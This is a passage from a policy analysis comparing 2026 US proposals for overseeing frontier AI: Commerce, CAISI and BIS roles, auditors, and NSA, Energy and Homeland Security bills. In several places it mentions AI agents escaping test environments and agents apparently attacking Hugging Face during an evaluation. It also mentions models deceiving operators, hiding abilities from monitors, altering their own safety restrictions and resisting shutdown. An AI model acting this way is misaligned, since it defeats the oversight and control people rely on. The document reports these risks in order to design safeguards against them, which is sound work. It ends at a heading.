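Several rival proposals also rely on Commerce but would not create the same kind of enforcement office. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and a possible next chair, published a framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, the framework would have NIST write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including AI agents that escape secure testing environments. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model.

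Senator Mark Warner's outline of the SAFE AI Act, released on 19 November, likewise gives NIST the lead in testing and verifying models. Both senators would give NIST a more important role than Obernolte and Trahan would. The senators' approach makes good use of NIST's expertise, but the closer NIST comes to deciding whether a company has passed, the more it resembles a regulator.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the blueprint would require developers to take part in CAISI evaluations before releasing models. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies whose models it evaluates. Khan concludes that the requirement would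 constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot stop its products, although Anthropic, a competitor with a similar interest, proposed eight days later that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail testing. The blueprint's design still has some value, because mandatory testing would let officials learn about a dangerous model before the public had it and then use whatever other powers they have. After June, that could mean another export order, which would not give developers the predictable system they say they want.

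*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), published by the centre-left policy institute Third Way, proposes that either CAISI or licensed auditors decide before release whether a model is safe enough for the public. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Decisions to block a model would be time-limited and reversible as far as possible. Sexton criticises both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act because neither requires anyone, public or private, to decide before launch whether a model should be blocked.

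| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | The new office, with NIST and others; CISA for cybersecurity | The developer, then the office | The office |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI, as voluntary guidance | CAISI and licensed auditors | No required decision before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The Under Secretary | Auditors | The Secretary, by emergency order |
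| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent experts | Release depends on an audit; no enforcer named |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, together with developers | CAISI, with yearly outside audits | CAISI cannot |
| Third Way's plan | CAISI | CAISI or licensed auditors | The body that vets the model |

The Romney bill of 2024 would have required a review of each model at release, but it did not cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but a developer can release a model without prior approval if it publishes its report. Many of the 2026 incidents began inside companies or during testing, so the FRONTIER Act covers the more neglected danger. But a review before release matters most for open-weight models, because no emergency order can recall them. A law could combine the two approaches by giving the office continuous oversight and a short, fixed period in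 which to object to a release.

### The risk to NIST

The usual objection to putting enforcement in Commerce is that it would damage the voluntary relationships NIST depends on. If CAISI's findings could lead to a fine, company lawyers would want to approve every conversation, and engineers might stop telling the government about problems it had not found.

A separate office would address part of this objection, because NIST could write test methods and CAISI could run the tests while an official in that office decided whether a company had broken the law. Khan points out that binding rules require notice and comment. NIST could update its tests without that process if Congress allowed the office's rules to adopt the updated tests.

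The separation would be incomplete, however, because the Commerce Secretary would still oversee both. The FRONTIER Act would not prevent the Secretary from suspending a model over CAISI's findings from a voluntary test. A developer that expected this might postpone testing until it had fixed the worst problems, and CAISI would then lose the chance to study them.

Supporters can reply that the bill would require much of this candour. A large developer would have to tell the Under Secretary about catastrophic risks from internal use, so hiding them from CAISI would gain it little and could expose it to penalties. Anthropic also continued to cooperate with government testers after the June order, although a company can provide access without being candid.

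The objection is therefore weaker against a separate office than against the plans to make NIST itself the examiner. Limiting what CAISI may pass to enforcers would weaken it further. A complete ban on sharing would be hard to defend, though, because officials would have to stay silent about a model they believed was about to cause a disaster.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on private auditors hired by the developers they audit. Sexton warns that these auditors could become rubber stamps if Congress designs the system badly. The small number of clients increases that risk. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so an auditor that offended one could lose about a fifth of its market.

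Under the bill, an applicant for an auditor's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test a company's safeguards. Once licensed, the auditor must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report first. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the auditor approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had identified the failure and the developer did not correct it. Auditors therefore have good reason to report problems in writing.

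These rules are stricter than the September accord's. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

The bill still has some weaknesses. It forbids developers to make payment for the yearly compliance audit depend on the result, but it does not apply that rule to the more important verification organisations, and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report. Licensed auditors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful, although without some protection few firms might accept the work, since one disaster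 could cost more than they could insure.

Auditors also depend on what people inside the company tell them. The June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* included whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act dropped them. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that an employee could report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

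The alternative is for government officials to assess the laboratories themselves. Khan argues that because there are so few laboratories, this could be faster and more independent than using an audit industry that does not yet exist. Sexton notes that officials would also find it easier to use classified information. Private auditors have the advantage of some distance from the White House, which matters after June. It would be harder for an official to punish a company for political reasons if a licensed auditor had just reported that its safeguards were adequate.

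Congress could keep that distance and still remove the worst conflict of interest by having the office assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a fee on the industry. Developers would still bear the cost, but they could no longer choose their auditor or threaten to hire another. CAISI could repeat a sample of the audits to catch careless ones, but the law would have to give it access to the models, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

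## The case for the export-control bureau, and the case against it

A new enforcement office in Commerce would need a statute, money and staff before it could stop the release of a model. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, already has licensing officers and investigators and can impose heavy penalties. In June its powers were used to take two models offline within hours. Some officials and analysts want it to have a role in enforcing whatever AI standards the government adopts, though they disagree about how large that role should be.

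### Three roles for BIS

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. BIS could play one of three roles.

| Role | What BIS would do about the model | Power under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | Write the safety rules, review the tests and decide whether the developer may release it | None over purely domestic use |
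| Enforcer | Restrict the model once CAISI finds in writing that it fails a standard | Only over exports and foreign access, and online access is disputed |
| Emergency backstop | Leave ordinary releases alone, but cut off foreign access in a crisis | Commerce claimed this power in June; no court has ruled on it |

None of the main bills would make BIS the lead regulator, and people who want the bureau to have more power over AI are usually concerned about China. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, supported the ENFORCE Act because it would have given BIS explicit authority over exports of dangerous AI systems and over foreign use of American cloud computing. It argued that a Chinese firm that acquires a finished model avoids the cost of the chips and data centres needed to train one. That argument supports controlling what China can get, but it doesn't settle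 who should decide whether a model is safe for Americans. Supporters of chip controls are even further from calling for BIS to be the lead regulator, since a senator can want to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China without wanting BIS to inspect American AI laboratories.

The Atlantic Council's plan comes closest to making BIS the enforcer. CAISI would review models for safety, CISA would contribute information about threats, and BIS could restrict a model only on a written CAISI finding. Sexton also thinks a CAISI with power over releases would fit well beside BIS, but he would let CAISI or licensed auditors decide, rather than BIS. Either plan needs a law that gives CAISI's findings some legal force.

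The backstop has the most support inside the government. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under the voluntary testing order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) had already put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the review, because it was backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

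Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the same threat more openly in October. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, and handles its relations with developers. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* says he vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate with the government. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that when interviewers asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were and cited past limits on encryption exports.

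Michael also said that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, so the refusal would have come at about 3:20 pm or later. An unnamed Anthropic source told Axios of a 90-minute deadline, which would have expired at 2:30 pm. The two accounts agree only if the company gave its final refusal well after that deadline.

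He is not asking for a licensing system. In September he opposed regulating AI before release and preferred to enforce existing laws when products cause problems (BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). In October Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the task force, described a milder arrangement in which outside auditors report to company boards and officials can check and enforce compliance (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

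Michael's version has a legal weakness. Export law lets BIS act when an item might reach a dangerous user or serve a dangerous purpose. A company's refusal to cooperate doesn't make its model any more likely to reach Chinese military intelligence, though it may mean the company has something to hide. If BIS imposed controls mainly to punish a refusal, it would have to give a different reason in the letter.

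### What the bureau would bring

The best argument for BIS is that it already has powers that other candidates would need Congress to grant, and a model with dangerous abilities could arrive before Congress acts. BIS can restrict foreign access to such a model the same day, using classified evidence it does not have to publish, and then send investigators to check that the company has complied.

The bureau also has long experience with intangible products. The Atlantic Council notes that it has controlled encryption tools and defence-related software for decades and has used its powers against surveillance vendors. But the encryption controls are an awkward precedent. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, says the Clinton administration loosened them in 1996 after it became clear that they left ordinary internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they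 worked.

A regulator of American developers could do little about a foreign laboratory training a dangerous model, but BIS may be able to deny the laboratory hardware because it controls chip exports. The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS could in principle make safety testing a condition of such approvals.

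The same rule shows that the bureau can supervise how buyers use a product after it leaves the country. National Law Review says that BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead. BIS could ask AI developers to run similar checks on foreign customers who want a model's most dangerous functions.

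These strengths support a role in enforcing standards more than in writing them. At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler, the bureau's head, on whether BIS had done its own analysis before the June letter. He did not present the bureau as a judge of AI models, saying that this kind of assessment belonged elsewhere in Commerce and naming CAISI. He also insisted that the letter rested on an evaluation of the model's risks rather than on a phone call. According to other accounts, CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, so either Kessler overstated their importance or those accounts are incomplete.

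### The 2024 plan to make developers report

BIS nearly took on a domestic role in AI once before. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required developers of large models and owners of large computing clusters to report to it every quarter, whether or not they exported anything.

The text in the Federal Register (2024) set two reporting thresholds. A company had to report if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or planned to do so within six months. It also had to report if it had, or planned to acquire, a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. At that peak, a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days, although real training runs more slowly. BIS would therefore have known which companies could train such a model as well as which were training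 one. It planned a separate survey, with a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Take a company that planned a large training run for August. By 15 April it would have had to email BIS about everything it planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent it questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, BIS could demand a corrected version within 14 days, and follow-up questions carried a seven-day deadline. The questions had to cover:

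- the company's training plans, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done in response;
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

BIS wanted to know whether testers had found that a model could copy itself, discover and exploit software flaws, or help people outside governments obtain biological weapons. Its definition of a covered model also mentioned systems that could escape human control through deception. These concerns applied even when no foreign customer was involved. If an American company had run a reckless hacking test in Texas with only American staff, BIS would have been entitled to ask for the results, although it could not have stopped the test.

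The bureau's authority to ask such questions came from Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not from export law. Section 705 lets the President demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents have delegated that power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS, and the bureau uses it to survey industries that matter to the military. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, said the proposal would build on the bureau's "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

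BIS connected model safety to defence by arguing that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. It also argued that the country had to prepare for enemies using such models. The second argument stretches the idea of an industrial survey, since it concerns what an opponent could do with a product more than what American industry can supply. But the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, which gave BIS some latitude.

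The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. By law, the answers would have stayed confidential unless the President decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. This would have protected trade secrets and sensitive test results, but it would also have kept outsiders from checking whether BIS was asking good questions or using the answers.

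The reporting rule also would not have given BIS any power to set a safety standard or delay a release. CEPA saw the rule as a possible first step towards export controls on models, because the reports would have shown officials which models to restrict. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted more domestic supervision. Its comment, *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements*, asked the bureau to create a registry of large collections of advanced chips inside the United States and to verify the entries more directly over time.

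BIS had already tested the idea with a mandatory survey in January 2024 but had not finalised the rule by mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump then rescinded the executive order that required Commerce to collect the reports, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

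So BIS can take on domestic duties if a law other than ECRA gives it the power. The 2024 plan is weaker evidence that BIS would perform them well, because collecting answers from a dozen companies takes much less skill than deciding that one of the answers is wrong. The plan's fate also shows the risk of basing the duty on an executive order, which the next President can cancel.

### Nationality is a poor test of danger

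Export law depends on who will receive an item and where, while a safety rule has to be based on what a model can do. The terms of the June order barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable but not an American criminal. The Atlantic Council argues that export controls work by targeting defined uses, such as building a weapon, and that BIS instead cut off every foreigner without naming a prohibited use.

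The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in the Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most engineers. That overstates the problem, because many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. The number affected could still be large, and the laboratories would lose safety researchers, among others.

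BIS can avoid some of this damage. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick made a similar exemption two weeks after the June order. For some dangers, it also makes sense to check whether the user is foreign, as when an intelligence service wants help breaking into American networks. But even a narrower order would apply only to foreigners, and a dangerous customer may be American.

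### A licence covers a transaction

An export licensing officer looks at an item, its recipient and its intended use. Someone enforcing AI standards would need to know whether the company's tests were any good, whether staff had ignored a warning, and whether the company's AI agents could switch off their own monitoring. Those questions are about how the company works, and they arise long before any sale.

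Defenders can point out that export licences come with conditions. The 2025 rule on model weights let companies in allied countries avoid licensing if they stored the weights securely, so BIS was already using access to foreign markets to influence security practices. It could require a CAISI test in the same way. The leading American developers all sell abroad, and few would give up those sales to avoid a test.

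Licensing would work reasonably well for finished products but badly for a model that the developer uses only internally. Developers also update their models often, so BIS would have to decide whether each new version needed another licence. Requiring one each time would bring the bureau a stream of urgent applications, but without that requirement a company could pass the test with one version and sell a rather different one.

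The bureau's remedies are also limited. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (War on the Rocks) that the government has no proportionate response when it finds a security problem, and falls back on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. He wants a new statutory agency instead. Commerce can narrow a restriction without lifting it, as it did in the letter exempting "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026), but that only changes who may use the model. Anthropic improved its filters during negotiations, but the bureau could not have ordered that repair under its ordinary powers.

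### Private letters and public rules

A letter to one company gives its competitors no guidance on what they must do. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the July hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of open rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said BIS had not put the June letter through an interagency review and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so the faster letter procedure also skips a check that might have caught a weak case.

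The Atlantic Council accepts that some technical details must stay secret but wants the grounds for restricting a model to be public. It asks Commerce to define which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Such criteria would have let OpenAI learn something useful from Anthropic's experience in June instead of having to guess.

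BIS can regulate openly, and it publishes most of its controls as rules. It is taking comments on the November chip rule until 19 January 2027, though the rule is already in force. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but at the same hearing he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials in a hurry will probably keep choosing letters as long as letters are quicker than rules and escape ordinary court review.

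Rasser also objects to secrecy because he thinks industry capture, the usual fear about a new regulator, better describes the existing system. If one company can get a rival's product taken down with a claim that nobody has independently checked, the government is already acting on private interests. Kessler would dispute that this happened in June, and a published finding would let outsiders judge who is right.

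### Customers abroad

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign users learn to buy elsewhere when they are cut off. The day after the June order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which companies can download and run on their own machines, and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its own model as safe from export controls.

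The article appeared less than three weeks after the order, which is too little time to train a frontier model, so the order can explain the advertising but not the products. The article also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Nearly all that growth must have come before the order, while foreigners could use American models freely, and low prices probably explain much of it. The figures do show that foreign customers have alternatives to American models.

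As a supporter of BIS could point out, any agency that shut down a model worldwide would upset the same customers. But a hospital in Lyon would have more reason to look for a Chinese or European supplier if the shutdown were aimed at foreigners, because that suggests the American government regards the hospital as a risk, whereas a shutdown for everyone suggests the product was unsafe. Cutting off foreigners may still be worthwhile if the model has an ability that rivals lack. If a similar model is free to download, BIS gives up the sale and the influence and prevents very little.

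Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models to stay open to the world and the government to regulate developers at home. They point to China, where more than 700 large models had completed a mandatory government filing by the end of 2025 and the industry kept moving fast. Loesel uses the same system as a warning about political control. Both can be right, because a government can review models quickly and still use the review for censorship.

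### Accidents at home

The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an evaluation, shows the largest gap in BIS's authority. An order forbidding foreigners to use the model would not have addressed the problem. When asked in September about the attack, Michael said he did not know what kind of regulation would have stopped it. A rule requiring developers to isolate and monitor their agents during tests might have helped, but ECRA does not give BIS the power to write one.

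Congress could give BIS that power, as the Defense Production Act nearly did for reporting in 2024. A new law could let the bureau inspect tests, order a company to fix its monitoring and fine it for refusing. This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for BIS, because much of the bureau's appeal is that it can act without waiting for Congress. In this role it would have to wait, as other agencies would.

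### What a new statute could change

Most of these objections concern the law that BIS applies, so Congress could address them by changing that law. A statute could extend the bureau's authority to domestic development, replace the nationality test with a test of what a model can do, exempt foreign staff, and require published criteria with a right of appeal. For emergencies, the Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of broad and continuing harm before the government suspends public access to a model. The commerce and intelligence committees in both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

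Other objections would apply to BIS in any new role. Legal authority to judge model safety would not give the bureau the expertise to do it well, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the technical depth for all of Commerce's AI work, export controls included. Allies know BIS as the office that restricts foreign access to technology, and may distrust its safety findings even when they are sound. The bureau's staff are used to handling confidential cases one company at a time. Congress could require them to publish more, but changing how they make decisions would take longer.

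These problems are serious for a lead regulator, which would have to set the standard itself and persuade others to trust it. They matter less if CAISI makes the technical finding and BIS only acts on it. But developers may tell CAISI less if BIS acts on what they disclose. To address this, the Atlantic Council argues that the thresholds for review should not depend on information companies volunteer. A law could use computing power or the results of mandatory tests instead.

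If the government's reading of export law is correct, the backstop needs no new statute, so it will remain whichever agency Congress picks. A new regulator could clear a model and Commerce could bar foreign access to it by letter the next day. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit BIS in the same law that creates the regulator, at least by requiring the bureau to obtain the regulator's technical finding before it restricts a model the regulator has approved.

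## The case for the security and energy departments

BIS would need another agency to tell it whether a model is dangerous. Some lawmakers would instead give the main role to agencies that already study the most serious dangers: the NSA for cyberattacks, the Energy Department for nuclear weapons and the Department of Homeland Security for attacks on infrastructure.

The first argument for these departments is that secrecy rules limit what civilian testers may know. If a model explains how to make part of a nuclear device, a tester without a security clearance cannot check whether the explanation is right, because the correct design is secret. Similarly, in cyber testing, a civilian who watches a model find a software flaw may not know that a military system has the same flaw. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can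 help developers but lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported.

Three bills would give these agencies power over developers. The table draws on MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act and on the texts of the other two, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

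| | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce writes the rules, the NSA tests | Homeland Security, through CISA | Energy Department |
| Coverage | "Covered foundation models" | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
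| Trigger | A first release, or deployment after substantial changes | An incident outside testing | Developing such a model for commercial use |
| Deadline | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | Company reports an incident within 15 days | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment; no time limit for a test |
| Power over a model | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Orders to restrict it or shut it down | No release by a developer that refuses to take part |
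| Penalties | None mentioned by MeriTalk | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | At least $1 million a day |
| Status | In two House committees | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

All three will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

### NSA review before release

Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would require much of what the June executive order left voluntary. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

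Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April if it uses the single extension described in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA recommends stopping the model from writing working exploits, the developer generally must do so before release. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model.

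That default would prevent officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. It would also make the NSA's workload a safety problem, because several developers could submit models in the same month, and the review of the hardest model to assess would be the most likely to run out of time. If "substantial modification" were defined broadly, the NSA would have to review many minor updates, but a narrow definition would let a developer add dangerous abilities between reviews.

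Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, but the NSA would have more power because its recommendations would largely decide whether a model could be released. Gottheimer had earlier proposed a much smaller role for the NSA in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which he and three colleagues introduced in June 2025. That bill would have had the agency write a security playbook for defending American AI against foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Advising companies on security is close to the NSA's existing work, but deciding whether they may release a model would be new.

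The sponsor, Gottheimer, may have chosen the agency partly because in 2025 he was the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA.

### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would create a seven-year programme of classified testing in the Energy Department. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. This duty could begin before the model is released, because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a covered training run.

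Testers would try to defeat a model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those expected from real attackers. They would then estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of control, an enemy's use of the model as a weapon, threats to infrastructure and a model's attempts to deceive its operators. The department would send the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

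The bill bans release only when a developer refuses to take part, and it sets no score that a model must reach. A developer that cooperates fully and receives an alarming report could lawfully release the model the next day, and the Energy Secretary would have no power to stop it. The bill also does not expressly require a developer to wait for the results before releasing a model.

The senators designed the programme mainly to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, a new office or a new agency. The programme would also have to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The Energy Department might therefore test models for a few years and then recommend that another agency regulate them.

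Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money. It also argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into active regulation. That growth is likely because the bill directs the department to propose standards and licensing requirements based on what it learns. But Congress would have to act again before the department could enforce them. Congress would also have to approve any change to the 10²⁶ threshold by joint resolution, so the programme could not quickly cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

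Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on the bill in September 2026, a year after they introduced it. They wrote that attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its pre-election recess, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of federal rules.

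The ATOMIC Act, a narrower bill by Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would keep the Energy Department closer to its speciality. The department's national laboratories would test whether models produce sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively. The bill would cover companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Whichever agency Congress chose as lead regulator could use the test results, so the programme need not compete with a new Commerce office or with CAISI.

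### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

The AI Kill Switch Act covers models after release. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the system down. Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or switching customers to an earlier version.

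Suppose a model that schedules work at a power company keeps running after a lawful instruction to shut down. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, then consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If they conclude that a covered incident has occurred, the Homeland Security Secretary can order a proportionate response. The developer must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn affected users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

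The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. That is more judicial protection than Anthropic had in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order, whereas the FRONTIER Act limits a final order to 90 days at a time.

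The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that an incident has happened, but it also covers many incidents that involve no harm. These include a model hiding an ability from a monitoring system or changing its own safety restrictions without permission. For unintended behaviour that does cause harm, the threshold is ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The bill relies on its proportionality requirement to stop officials from treating a minor malfunction like a disaster.

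Fifteen days is also a long wait for news of an emergency, compared with the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. Homeland Security could hear sooner from a victim or another agency, but it could not count on that.

The bill is least clear about testing. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would have reached July's Hugging Face breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Homeland Security could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company are no longer in one. It could add that the bill defines a covered system by the cost of its computing, whether or not customers can use it. Both arguments are plausible, but Congress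 could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a test affects outside systems.

Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so if the bill fails, he will have more influence over their agenda when the next Congress starts in January.

### Moving CAISI to another department

Congress could also leave regulation for later and move CAISI, the government's existing AI testing body, out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. They worried that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with CAISI's safety work.

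The Energy Department is the best technical match because it has nuclear-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The War Department understands the military uses of AI. The State Department's expertise is the least relevant to testing a model, but its diplomats could negotiate common testing standards with allies. A civilian testing centre could consult those diplomats without joining their department.

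The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law, calls for a study of moving the centre out of NIST. But the study would cover only a move to another office in Commerce or to a standalone agency within the department, so it would not settle whether a different department should do the work. Transformer did not expect CAISI to leave NIST soon.

Officials in the administration have similarly disagreed about who should run the tests. Gold's sources in *‘It feels like early COVID’* said that some favoured the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others replied that only CAISI was properly staffed and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Some people had also suggested moving CAISI into the White House. After CAISI announced three testing agreements in May, the White House told it to delete the announcement, stop communicating with the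 public and stay out of interagency meetings. The Energy or War department might value CAISI's advice more, but neither could protect it from such orders, because the President directs their secretaries too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would coordinate AI policy as head of the "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton's vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from Commerce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

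Clayton, a lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he has run both a civilian regulator and the intelligence community. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

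The force coordinates agencies but has no statutory power over developers, so it could not enforce a standard by itself. Its vice chairs have publicly favoured different approaches, with Michael threatening export controls and Kupor supporting outside audits. The force has also promised to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators, a wider public than intelligence agencies usually deal with.

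### Access to secrets

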